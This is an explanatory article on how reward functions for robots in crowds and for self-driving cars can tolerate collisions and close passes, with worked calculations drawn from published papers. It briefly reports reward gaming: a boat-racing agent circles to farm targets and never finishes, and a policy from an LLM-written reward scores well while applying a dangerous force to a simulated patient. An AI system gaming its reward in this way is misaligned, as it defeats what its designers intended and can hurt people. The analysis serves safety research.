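# How reward functions can make robots unsafe around people

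## What is a reward function, and how does it shape the way a robot moves near people?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. Each time the machine acts, a rule called the reward function scores the result, and over thousands of attempts the training procedure adjusts the machine's behaviour to make the total score as high as possible. An engineer usually writes the reward function by hand before training starts. Roboticists use this method to teach wheeled robots to cross busy rooms and robot arms to work beside people. In both jobs, the reward function has to represent everything the engineer wants, including the safety of people nearby, but a robot can get a high score while moving dangerously close to people or hitting them.

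A delivery robot has to reach a door ten metres away, and a person is standing halfway along the straight line to it. The engineer has written the simplest reward function that could work, which gives the robot one point for arriving and nothing otherwise.

The robot's state is the information it has at a given moment: its own position and velocity, the position of the door, and the position and velocity of the person. Its action is its next move, which for a wheeled robot usually means a speed and a direction. The policy is the learned rule that chooses each action based on the current state until the attempt ends. After each action the robot receives a reward, which here is zero at every step but the last.

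Training aims to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt. Engineers usually discount that sum so that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, a point that arrives after t seconds adds 0.9ᵗ to the return. At one metre per second, the robot needs ten seconds to reach the door, and its point is worth 0.35. If it takes eleven seconds, the point is worth 0.31. So the robot learns to hurry, although the engineer never wrote anything about speed. Because nobody can know in advance what the person will do, training increases the expected return, an average over the ways an attempt might go.

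### What the engineer leaves out

The person appears in the robot's state but not in its reward. Two routes that reach the door at the same moment therefore earn the same return, even if one passes two metres from the person and the other brushes their sleeve. If the straight line is slightly quicker and contact would not slow the robot down, the robot learns to take the straight line. If contact would slow it down, the robot learns to go round the person as tightly as it can, as it would go round a pillar.

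The general point goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its path. The paper says that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", and a robot trained on it may do serious damage for a tiny gain on the task.

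A penalty for breaking the vase protects the vase, but Amodei and colleagues worried that the list of such penalties would be long, since nobody can name every disruption in advance. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, uses the same box example and adds scratched furniture and "bumping into humans" to the list. Protecting people requires several penalties, because how near the robot comes, how hard it touches and whether it cuts across someone's path are separate quantities, and a penalty on one does little for the others. Penalizing every change also works badly, because, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out, a robot trained to keep the world in its initial state would resist changes that other people make.

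A reward function can also go wrong by rewarding the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers rewarded the agent for its score, assuming that a high score would mean a finished race. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The rammed boats are more like the vase example, because the targets more than made up for anything the agent lost in those crashes.

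### The standard reward for crowds

Researchers who train robots for crowds add other terms to the reward for reaching the door. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton et al., 2022) reviews the reward functions in earlier work on simulated crowds. All of them reward reaching the goal and penalize collisions. Some also reward each bit of progress towards the goal. This is a form of reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide learning when the reward for reaching the goal is too rare to learn from. Some reward a comfortable walking speed or penalize every time step. None of the five components the paper lists covers passing close to a person without touching them.

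A widely used robot navigation formula does include one. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018), an EPFL paper presented at a robotics conference in 2019, gives it as follows:

| What happens during a time step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot touches a person | −0.25 |
| The gap d to the nearest person is under 0.2 m | −0.1 + d/2 |
| The robot reaches its goal | +1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

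The gap is the smallest distance between the robot's edge and the person's edge during the step. The proximity penalty is 0.1 when the robot is almost touching someone, 0.05 at ten centimetres and zero at twenty. It applies again at every step the robot spends inside that zone. In the usual set-up, a collision also ends the attempt, so the robot loses the chance to earn the goal point as well as the 0.25 collision penalty. The sizes of the collision penalty and the goal reward together determine how much collision risk the robot will accept.

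The EPFL group took the formula from earlier work at MIT, *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016; a different Chen and a different Liu). The MIT paper has the same four cases, but its proximity term is −0.1 − d/2. Read literally, this penalizes the robot more as it backs away from a person, until the penalty disappears at 0.2 m. The minus sign is probably a mistake, since the accompanying text describes a penalty for getting too close. *Reward Shaping with Subgoals for Social Navigation* (2021) repeats it. The EPFL version has a plus sign, as does *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, December 2025), which uses the same numbers throughout. By then, the goal point and the collision penalty had not changed in nine years.

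To work out the effect on the delivery robot, suppose that the robot and the person are both discs 0.3 m in radius. The robot moves at 1 m/s, has a discount of 0.9 per second, and goes round the person in two straight legs. For the straight route under the door-only reward, suppose too that contact does not slow the robot.

| Route | Length | Return, door-only reward | Return, standard reward |
|---|---|---|---|
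| Straight into the person | 10.00 m | 0.349 | −0.16 |
| Past the person with a 5 cm gap | 10.09 m | 0.346 | 0.30 or less |
| Past with a gap just over 20 cm | 10.13 m | 0.344 | 0.344 |
| Past with a 1 m gap | 10.56 m | 0.329 | 0.329 |

With the door-only reward, the best route runs through the person, by a margin of three thousandths of a point. With the standard reward, the best route goes around the person, because the penalty for even one time step at five centimetres is larger than the gain from the shortcut. This route passes just over twenty centimetres from the person, since keeping a greater distance takes longer without increasing the reward.

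Chen and colleagues at MIT expected two well-trained agents to pass about 0.2 m apart, a distance set by a threshold in their reward function. When an early version of their network left more than 0.4 m, they described the result as "too much slack" and treated it as a shortcoming for further training to remove. A pedestrian might well have preferred the wider gap, and a larger threshold would have made the robot pass further away.

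### The simulated crowd

Most of the evidence on these rewards comes from simulation, and much of that from one simple design, which the EPFL group released as code under the name CrowdNav. It represents the robot and each pedestrian as a disc on a plane. The pedestrians start at random points on a circle four metres in radius and head for the opposite side, so their paths cross near the middle, and the robot has to get through. Chen and colleagues at EPFL let their robot choose among 80 actions (five speeds in sixteen directions). They had it imitate 3,000 demonstration runs, then trained it by reinforcement learning for 10,000 more, which took about ten hours on a desktop processor. Zhou and colleagues use five pedestrians on the four-metre circle for a sparse crowd and twenty on a six-metre circle for a dense one, and they give each pedestrian a new destination on arrival so that the traffic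 never clears.

The simulated pedestrians move according to a rule called ORCA, for optimal reciprocal collision avoidance. At each step, a pedestrian has a preferred velocity, straight towards its destination. ORCA rules out velocities that would lead to a collision with a neighbour and picks the remaining velocity closest to the preferred one. The rule is called reciprocal because it assumes that the neighbour is following it too, so each of them makes only part of the correction. It uses only present positions and velocities, does not predict where anyone is going, and relies on frequent updates to keep people apart. Real pedestrians cooperate less reliably. Some experiments make the robot invisible to the simulated pedestrians, who then avoid only one another.

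After training, the researchers test the robot in several hundred new crowds. They measure the success rate, which is the share of runs in which the robot reaches its goal without touching anyone, and the collision rate, which is the share in which it hits someone. The remaining runs time out, after 30 seconds in Zhou and colleagues' tests, typically because the robot has frozen in front of a crowd it can't find a way through. Papers also report the average time to the goal and the minimum distance, which is the closest the robot came to anyone in a run, averaged over runs.

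Discomfort is harder to compare across papers. The EPFL group reports the fraction of time with a gap under 0.2 m, while Zhou and colleagues count approaches within 0.5 m. Their reward function still penalizes closeness only under 0.2 m, so a robot can stay between 0.2 m and 0.5 m for any length of time, causing what the paper defines as discomfort, without lowering its return.

That mismatch between the measures and the reward is typical. When Zhou and colleagues grade a finished robot, safety carries the largest weight in their overall index, 0.40, against 0.25 for success and 0.08 for efficiency. But the robot trains on the return, not on that index, and once collisions become rare, the return depends mostly on how quickly the robot reaches its goal. In the EPFL tests with an invisible robot, for which the researchers had removed the proximity penalty, the best policy reached its goal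 every time, in an average of 10.46 seconds, and earned an average return of 0.342. The point for reaching the goal, discounted over 10.46 seconds, comes to 0.33 by itself.

### Four causes of the same collision

A robot that hits someone may have a bad reward function, but it may also have misread the scene, failed to carry out its own command, or had too little training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists more causes in a chapter on failed projects, including simulator bugs and faulty safety layers. The collision alone seldom shows which cause was responsible. After a Coco delivery robot crashed in Chicago, the company told reporters that the cause "was not a sensor malfunction", according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, and it gave its remote operators new instructions about bus shelters. A bystander could hardly have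 guessed that remote operators had anything to do with the crash.

A perception fault gives the policy a wrong state. In October 2026 a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a junction on a red light and collided with a city bus. The driver braked hard, and up to nine passengers were hurt as people standing in the bus fell, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026) reports. The robot's maker, Starship Technologies, contacted the police and opened an internal investigation. If the robot misread the light, a different reward function would not have helped, because a robot that takes red for green will drive into the road however heavily its designers penalise crossing on red.

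In a control fault, the policy receives the correct state and gives a sensible command, but the robot does something else. For example, the policy commands a stop and the wheels keep sliding. Control faults cannot occur in CrowdNav, because both the EPFL group and Zhou and colleagues assume that the robot reaches any commanded velocity instantly. The EPFL simulator also gives the policy everyone's exact position and velocity. That is unrealistic, but it is useful for studying rewards because it leaves fewer possible causes when the robot hits someone.

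Incomplete training is the remaining possible cause, and its effect can be large. Zhou and colleagues trained the same kind of policy with the same standard reward twice, once in sparse crowds and once in dense ones, and tested both in dense crowds. The robot trained in sparse crowds collided in 31.2 percent of runs and the other in 12.9 percent, a drop of more than half with no change to the reward function. They then added a penalty for abrupt changes in the curvature of the robot's path, which has nothing to do with people, and the collision rate in dense crowds fell again, to 9.8 percent. So an improvement after a change of reward does not prove that the old one rewarded the wrong behavior, because the new one may have been easier to learn from. The two kinds of fault also overlap in *muPRL* (2024), a catalogue of real faults in reinforcement learning programs, which lists reward functions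 separately from the training process but counts a reward too sparse for the agent to learn from as a reward fault.

A reward fault in the stricter sense is an objective that, in the words of Amodei and colleagues, leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Better cameras and motors do not remove it, and longer training makes the robot more consistent at the harmful behaviour. Engineers can check for it directly, at least in simulation, by running the policy that hits people and a more cautious one through the same crowds and comparing their returns under the reward function as written. If the cautious policy has the higher return, training stopped short of the best available behaviour. If the policy that hits people has the higher return, the fault is in the reward function.

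## How much collision risk does a reward function accept?

A collision penalty makes hitting someone worse than missing them, but it doesn't settle how much risk is worth taking to reach the goal. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to measure how much risk a reward function accepts in self-driving cars, and the method works just as well for robots in crowds.

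The method compares three imaginary trips. The car reaches its destination in the first, drives faultlessly until it crashes halfway in the second, and stays parked in the third. Almost anyone would rank reaching the destination first, staying parked second and crashing last. An engineer can add up the rewards for each trip and check whether the totals follow the same order.

If they do, the next step is to find out how large a gamble the reward function favours. Suppose that an attempt ends in the crash with probability q and otherwise succeeds. Its expected return is then (1 − q) × success + q × crash. Setting this equal to the return for staying parked and solving for q gives

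q = (success − parked) / (success − crash).

The tolerated collision probability, q, is the crash risk below which driving gives the car a higher average reward than staying parked. In an example from Knox and colleagues, success is worth 10, staying parked −5 and a crash −10. Then q is 15/20, or 75 percent, so driving gives the higher average reward as long as the car has fewer than three crashes for each success.

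### Rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. In one of the ten, a collision seemed to be impossible. Of the other nine papers' reward functions, seven gave a higher return to a drive that ended in a crash than to staying parked.

The usual reason is that these rewards give the car points continuously for driving well, and the points from half a trip far exceed the penalty for a crash. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point for each metre of progress. By Knox and colleagues' account, it deducts 0.00002 of a point for a collision that does the maximum damage. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route therefore scores 501 points, compared with zero for staying parked. A reward for highway driving deducts 10 points for a collision, about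 what the car gains in a third of a second at 80 km/h. Six of the seven rewards were written for ordinary driving. The other was written for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that nobody should judge it by real-world safety standards.

The two remaining reward functions put the trips in the right order, so they have a tolerated collision probability below 100 percent. One was for crossing junctions where the view may be blocked. Success earns 0.8, the crash −10.1, and waiting until time runs out −1, because every time step costs a hundredth of a point. That gives 1.8/10.9, or 16.5 percent. The other belongs to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds of pedestrians, and comes to 3.8 percent. It is the strictest of the nine, with a collision penalty of at least 500 points that grows with the square of the car's speed. (The paper prints a return of −515.71 for this crash,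 which omits the speed term. The final figure is right, and matches a return of about −2,342.)

Knox and colleagues converted their results into kilometres per collision to compare them with human drivers. LeTS-Drive's reward, which accepts a 3.8 percent risk of collision on a 40-metre trip, breaks even at about one collision per kilometre. The junction reward breaks even at one every 110 metres. As a low bar for safety, the researchers took the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the effect of being over the legal alcohol limit. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. Even under LeTS-Drive's, driving would still be worthwhile at 2,000 times that crash rate.

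These results assume particular speeds and route lengths. They also leave out discounting, which Knox and colleagues regard as an aid to learning rather than part of the task. Different assumptions would change the results, but very probably not by a factor of 2,000.

### Rewards for robots in crowds

The crowd-navigation papers do not include this test, so the figures below are new calculations from their published reward functions.

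The simplest calculation counts only the rewards that end an attempt and assigns zero to standing still. The tolerated collision probability is then the goal reward divided by the sum of the goal reward and the size of the collision penalty. For the standard rewards of +1 and −0.25, this is 1/1.25, or 80 percent. A robot that hits someone in four out of five attempts earns as much on average as one that never sets off. Over the eight-metre route across the circle in the simulator that Chen and colleagues built at EPFL, this works out at one collision every six metres. The penalty is only a quarter the size of the reward for arriving, though Zhou and colleagues call it "a strong negative reward".

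Two newer papers use larger penalties. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, October 2026) gives +1 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for hitting a person, which means accepting a collision risk of up to 67 percent. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) gives +10 and −20, which lowers the limit to 33 percent. *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same two values.

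All three papers also reward the robot for getting closer to its goal, so a robot that crashes halfway has already earned half of that reward. Shen and colleagues give 4 points per metre. On an eight-metre route, a successful robot therefore earns 32 points for progress and 10 for arriving. A robot that crashes halfway earns 16 points for progress and loses 20 for the collision, for a total of −4 points. The progress reward raises the tolerated collision probability from 33 percent to 42/46, or about 91 percent.

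| Reward function and terms counted | Success | Crash halfway | Standing still | Tolerated collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward, final rewards only | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 80% |
| Van Der Meer and colleagues, final rewards only | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 67% |
| The same, with 0.03 per metre | 1.24 | −0.38 | 0 | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues, final rewards only | 10 | −20 | 0 | 33% |
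| Liu and colleagues, with 2 per metre | 26 | −12 | 0 | 68% |
| Shen and colleagues, with 4 per metre | 42 | −4 | 0 | 91% |

The table leaves out several smaller terms that affect the H2INT figure. Shen and colleagues subtract up to 2.5 points for each step the robot spends within 25 centimetres of someone, and they give no reward for progress during that step. If the robot spends one quarter-second step almost touching the person before it hits them, 91 percent falls to about 85. They also subtract 0.025 for every step, so standing still lowers the total too. Including this penalty raises the figure to about 90, assuming quarter-second steps, a robot that moves at 1 m/s and a time limit of 30 seconds. Discounting matters more for the standard reward. The collision comes four seconds before the robot would have reached the goal, so it is discounted less than the point for arriving, and 80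 percent becomes 72.

Route length makes a much bigger difference. Under the H2INT reward, once the goal is more than ten metres away, a crash halfway earns more than standing still, as it did for seven of the nine driving rewards, because the progress points exceed the collision penalty. Shen and colleagues do not give the distance from start to goal, but it was probably more than ten metres, since their robot's average path was between 19 and 24 metres long. Under Liu and colleagues' reward, the goal would have to be more than 20 metres away, but no two points are that far apart in their simulated space, a square with 12-metre sides.

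Liu and colleagues call their progress term "potential-based", after a kind of reward shaping that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. This shaping speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. It gives every state a number, called its potential, and rewards the robot for the change in potential at each step. The best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if these rewards cancel out over the whole attempt. Here, the last step would have to subtract every progress point, whether the robot had arrived, crashed or run out of time. Success would then be worth 10 again and the crash −20, and the tolerated collision probability would return to 33 percent. Neither paper's formula subtracts the points, so a robot that hits someone keeps the progress points it received on the way.

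### What a second is worth

A delivery robot often has to choose between squeezing past someone now and waiting a second to pass with more room. It seldom has to choose between setting off and standing still forever. In both cases, the reward function sets the trade-off between collision risk and delay.

Under the H2INT reward, a robot loses 0.025 points at each time step. If it hits someone just before the goal, it misses the 10 points it was about to receive and loses another 20, a difference of 30 points. Shen and colleagues do not say how long a step lasts. If it is a quarter of a second, as in Van Der Meer and colleagues' simulator, saving one second saves 0.1 points. Without discounting, that offsets an added collision risk of 0.1/30, or one collision in 300 trips. A robot that made 300 trips a day and saved a second on each by cutting closer to people could therefore hit one person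 every day without lowering its total reward.

The standard reward function penalizes delay only through discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, arriving one second later reduces the +1 reward for reaching the goal by 10 percent, or 0.10. A collision at the goal replaces that +1 with −0.25, a loss of 1.25. To save one second, a robot maximizing this reward would therefore accept up to 0.10/1.25, or 8 percentage points, of added collision risk, which is about one extra collision in 12 passes.

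| Reward function | Discounting | Added collision risk worth one second |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues at EPFL | 0.9 per second | 1 in 12 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.99 per step, assuming 0.25 s steps | 1 in 32 |
| Shen and colleagues | 0.99 per step, assumed | 1 in 60 |
| Shen and colleagues | none, assumed | 1 in 300 |

The first two rows have the same goal reward and collision penalty. Only the discounting differs, and it changes the collision risk a robot would accept to save a second by more than a factor of two. Under the H2INT reward, discounting could change that risk by a factor of five. Engineers usually choose the discount factor to make training work, and they may not notice that they are also changing how much risk the robot accepts.

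### Why trained robots collide less often than this

Robots trained with these rewards usually have collision rates far below the tolerated probability. Zhou and colleagues' robot, trained on the standard reward, hit someone in 6.6 percent of runs in sparse crowds, compared with a tolerated 80 percent. The H2INT robot collided in 1 to 12 percent of runs, depending on the crowd. Van Der Meer and colleagues report that the three versions of their robot hit people in at most 0.3 percent of runs.

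The tolerated collision probability is the risk above which an attempt is not worth making. Training optimizes for the best attempt, which may carry less risk than that. If a safe route takes no longer than a risky one, the safe route has the higher return under any of these rewards. A robot will go ahead at a risk near 80 percent only if every way forward is about that dangerous and waiting would not help.

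The figures also do not predict which robot will be safest. If only the final rewards count, Van Der Meer and colleagues' reward has a higher tolerated collision probability than H2INT's, yet their robot hit fewer people. However, the tests were too different for a fair comparison. Van Der Meer and colleagues tested their robot among at most ten people, who could see it and make way for it, while the H2INT robot had its worst results among thirty people who ignored it.

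The collision risk that a reward function allows for each second saved is probably the better guide to everyday behaviour, because a robot in a crowd is always trading small delays against small risks. But this measure describes only a fully trained robot.

### The case for small penalties

A serious argument for keeping the collision penalty small is that a large one can stop a robot from learning. An untrained robot crashes constantly. Suppose that early in training it hits someone in half its attempts and reaches its goal in the rest. Under the standard reward, an attempt still averages 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.38 points, so the robot keeps trying and improves. With +10 for success, −20 for a collision and no reward for progress, an attempt averages −5 points. Standing still scores zero, so the robot learns not to move and never gets the practice that would have made it safe.

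Knox and colleagues accept that a collision penalty can stop a robot from moving, but they don't think this justifies a lenient reward function. Whether a given penalty has this effect depends on how good the robot already is, so a penalty that suits a beginner is too small for an expert. The reward function is supposed to describe the task, which does not change as the robot improves. They suggest starting with an already competent robot, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training. The second approach counts as temporary reward shaping, and because the shaping ends, it does not affect which policy is best.

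Crowd researchers already give their robots a head start. Van Der Meer and colleagues, like the EPFL group, had their robot imitate demonstrations before reinforcement learning began. Shen and colleagues made the early crowds easier by having most pedestrians react to the robot at first and fewer as it improved. Such a head start makes the argument for a penalty of only 0.25 much weaker.

The right collision penalty depends on how badly a collision with the particular robot would hurt someone, so no formula can choose it. If the goal reward is 1, limiting the tolerated collision probability to 1 percent requires a penalty of 99, about 400 times the standard one, and limiting it to one in ten thousand requires 9,999. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money so that engineers don't have to invent the weights. Governments already do this for deaths. In 2020, the US Department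 of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million when weighing small risks against costs, but there is no such official value for a bruised shin or a frightened pedestrian.

### Other checks before training

The comparison of trips covers two of the eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Another check is for unsafe reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide how the car drives without a guarantee that the best policy stays the same. They found shaping in 13 of the 19 driving papers. None of the eight papers they had studied closely kept the shaping separate from the real objective or showed that it was harmless. One paper penalized every lane change, which discourages a car from moving over even to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

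An engineer can also list everything people would care about and check whether the reward function has a term for each item. The four crowd rewards in this section all fail this check on at least one point, because they penalize a collision equally however fast the robot is moving. LeTS-Drive's penalty takes speed into account. The opposite mistake is to count the same harm twice. If one term penalizes collisions and another penalizes repair bills, both count damage to the car, which makes it hard to tell how much weight the reward gives to injuries.

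Knox and colleagues also checked whether papers describe their tasks fully. Only one of the ten they studied gave its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an attempt. The H2INT paper also omits some of this information, so the collision risk worth taking to save one second under its reward could be one in 60 or one in 300.

Engineers most often design reward functions by trial and error. They write one, train a robot, watch what it does, adjust the weights and try again. Researchers behind eight driving papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all of them had worked this way. Trial and error catches blatant failures, which Knox and colleagues suspect is why they found no catastrophic loopholes in the published rewards. But it fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one simulator and one length of training, and nobody knows how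 the robot will behave in other conditions. A collision penalty tuned until the robot stops hitting simulated ORCA pedestrians may be too small to stop it hitting real ones. Knox and colleagues see two legitimate uses for the method: tuning shaping rewards that the engineer keeps separate from the real objective, and correcting the objective when a robot's behaviour reveals something the engineer had failed to consider.

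Language models can now run this loop themselves, writing candidate reward functions as code, training a policy on each, then keeping and revising the best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six such systems and shows that a high-scoring policy can still be unsafe. In one task, a robot arm had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. A policy that scored well on the task's own reward at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Two of the researchers also rated videos of the trained robots, and on assistive tasks like this one, their judgments of success correlated only weakly with the benchmark scores (0.36). The paper suggests that video is a poor guide here because contact force is hard to see. The study was small, but the force measurement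 does not depend on the ratings.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

The test with three trips asks whether a reward function agrees with people about one obvious case. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extended the idea to any number of cases and gave the result a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of robot runs and says which is better in each. The engineer then calculates the returns of the same runs and counts the pairs on which the reward function agrees with the person. If there are no ties, the score is

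(agreements − disagreements) / (agreements + disagreements),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. A fuller version of the formula adjusts for ties.

The paper's example uses the parked car again. Success is worth 10 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option is a drive that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes, which has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks this drive above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. The four options make six pairs. The reward function ranks five of them as most people would and one the opposite way, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

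Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps by asking 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a simple grid world in which an agent has to find food and water. When participants saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time. This rose to 93 percent when they also saw the score, and to 95 percent when they saw both the score and a chart of the rankings. The "expert" ranking in this experiment came from the task's own measure of success, so it was less noisy than a real person's would be.

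Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave eleven practitioners the harder task of tuning eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must touch down between two flags. Six of them saw the score after each change. Agents trained on this group's final rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of test runs, compared with 20 percent for the five practitioners who did not see the score (p = 0.042). The group that saw the score also reported a workload about 30 percent lower, but still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the other group. The groups were so small that the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and neither experiment involved a robot near people.

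The score can hide a reward function's tolerance for collisions because it gives every pair the same weight. In the parked-car example, 0.67 looks fairly good, even though the one disagreement is about whether to accept a 10 percent chance of a crash. If the gamble is left out, the score rises to 1. The standard crowd reward would also score 1 on success, standing still and a crash, because its values of +1, 0 and −0.25 are in the right order. Its tolerance for an 80 percent chance of collision shows up only if someone adds a risky attempt to the list and ranks it below standing still.

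## What happens when a mobile robot's reward ignores how close people are?

Reward functions for crowd robots rarely ignore closeness altogether. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning for this task, reports that all the work it covers penalizes a robot for coming closer to a person than some minimum distance. In the standard reward function, that distance is 0.2 m. The anthropologist Edward Hall defined much wider zones in his work on proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another. His intimate zone, which *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022) describes as the space for embracing or whispering, extends to 0.45 m. A robot can therefore pass 0.25 m from a stranger, well inside that zone, and the standard reward function won't penalize it for being too close.

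In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) trained the same robot in simulation with and without a reward term for closeness to people, to see what the term changes.

### One robot, four rewards

The researchers used two existing navigation methods, AttnGraph (from Liu and colleagues' 2022 paper) and MultiSoc. Both are neural networks that represent the robot and people as a graph and learn which people matter most. The robot detects people within 5 m in every direction and receives their positions but not their velocities. It shares the space with 15 ORCA pedestrians. They either cross a circle or walk along a corridor, and in both cases they get a new destination whenever they arrive. The researchers trained each combination of method and reward three times, from different random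 seeds, and tested all the resulting policies on the same 100 runs.

The robot always earns 10 points for reaching its goal, loses 10 for a collision and gains one for each metre of progress. On a ten-metre route, that makes success worth 20 points and a crash halfway −5, which gives a tolerated collision probability of 80 percent. The four reward functions differ only in one added term:

- nothing;
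- a distance penalty from Nishimura and Yonetani (2020), in *L2B*, which is the standard proximity penalty under another name (half the shortfall below 0.2 m);
- a relative-velocity penalty from Maddumage, Kodagoda and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Velocity-Based Reward Model for Socially-Aware Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which grows when the robot and a person are closing fast;
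- a graded field around each person, which is Soualhi and colleagues' own proposal.

The differences were largest in the corridor. In this table, ± is the standard deviation across the three seeds, and the closest approach is an average over runs.

| Method | Added term | Collision rate | Closest approach | Time within 0.45 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGraph | None | 27% ± 2 | 0.16 m | 10.9% |
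| AttnGraph | Distance | 31% ± 9 | 0.34 m | 7.9% |
| AttnGraph | Relative velocity | 37% ± 2 | 0.35 m | 6.6% |
| AttnGraph | Graded field | 23% ± 2 | 0.67 m | 5.5% |
| MultiSoc | None | 38% ± 5 | 0.19 m | 10.1% |
| MultiSoc | Distance | 33% ± 3 | 0.35 m | 8.7% |
| MultiSoc | Relative velocity | 19% ± 0 | 0.61 m | 8.8% |
| MultiSoc | Graded field | 20% ± 5 | 0.71 m | 8.2% |

In the circle, collision rates ranged only from 10 to 16 percent. The graded field again had the lowest rate for both methods, though only one percentage point below no added term, and it increased the average closest approach from 0.48 m to 0.65 m for AttnGraph and to 0.58 m for MultiSoc. Keeping more distance slows the robot. Corridor trips took 8 percent longer with the graded field than with no added term for AttnGraph, and 17 percent longer for MultiSoc.

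### Close passes without a collision

With no human-aware term in the reward, the AttnGraph robots that got through the corridor without touching anyone, and so counted as successes, still came within 16 cm of a person on average. They spent 6.4 percent of their time within 25 cm of someone.

Better robots also get close to people. Van Der Meer and colleagues tested three versions of their robot in an open space. None hit a moving pedestrian, and all reached the goal in at least 99.8 percent of runs, but they were within half a metre of someone for 10 to 13 percent of their path. A simpler network, which also hit no pedestrians in that test, was that close for 19 percent of its path. These robots had trained with the same 0.2 m threshold.

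A change that reduces collisions can also increase close passes. The curvature penalty that Zhou and colleagues used reduced collisions in dense crowds, but it also raised their measure of approaches within half a metre from 7.6 to 9.0 percent. An engineer who tracked only the collision rate would see a clear improvement and miss the increase in close passes.

Soualhi and colleagues measured closeness only in runs where the robot reached its goal, because runs that end in a crash are short and would distort the averages. This is reasonable, but it excludes the worst encounters, and it excludes more of them for the robots that crash most. The researchers noticed a similar effect when they restricted the robot's field of view. In several weak set-ups, the gaps between the robot and people grew as the success rate fell, and the researchers suspected that the robot was having easier encounters.

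This bias probably works against the graded field, since its robots finished more corridor runs and so had more of the difficult ones counted. The relative-velocity result for AttnGraph is more suspect, because only 59 percent of those runs succeeded. A rough correction is to count every collision as a gap of zero and leave out the timeouts. The order then stays the same, with an average closest approach in the corridor of 0.12 m with no added term, 0.22 m with the velocity penalty and 0.51 m with the graded field.

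### A term meant to protect people can raise collisions

Even after that correction, AttnGraph with the velocity penalty stayed further from people on average than AttnGraph with no added term, but it hit them in 37 percent of corridor runs, compared with 27 percent without the penalty. Results varied little between seeds in both cases, so the difference is probably real.

The effect of the distance penalty is harder to judge. The average collision rate was higher with the penalty in three of the four comparisons (both methods in the circle, and AttnGraph in the corridor). But the AttnGraph corridor rate varied by 9 points between seeds, and a rate near 30 percent measured on 100 runs has a standard error of almost 5 points. We can't conclude from three seeds that the penalty does harm, but the results are reason enough not to assume it helps.

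Soualhi and colleagues don't explain why the velocity penalty hurt AttnGraph but halved MultiSoc's collisions in the same corridor. One possibility is that the robots had to infer velocities from successive positions, and one network did this better than the other. Another is that swerving away from one person puts the robot in front of the next. Whatever the cause, the effect of a reward term also depends on the network that learns from it, so an engineer can't tell from the term alone whether it will make a robot safer.

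### Why a threshold teaches so little

A threshold penalty is zero almost everywhere. A robot receives no penalty whether it is 30 cm or 3 m from someone, so training has no immediate signal about which position is better. The robot may also cross the penalized zone between time steps. If it and a pedestrian move towards each other at 1 m/s each, the gap shrinks by half a metre in a quarter-second step, so the robot can go from a gap of 30 cm to a collision without receiving the proximity penalty.

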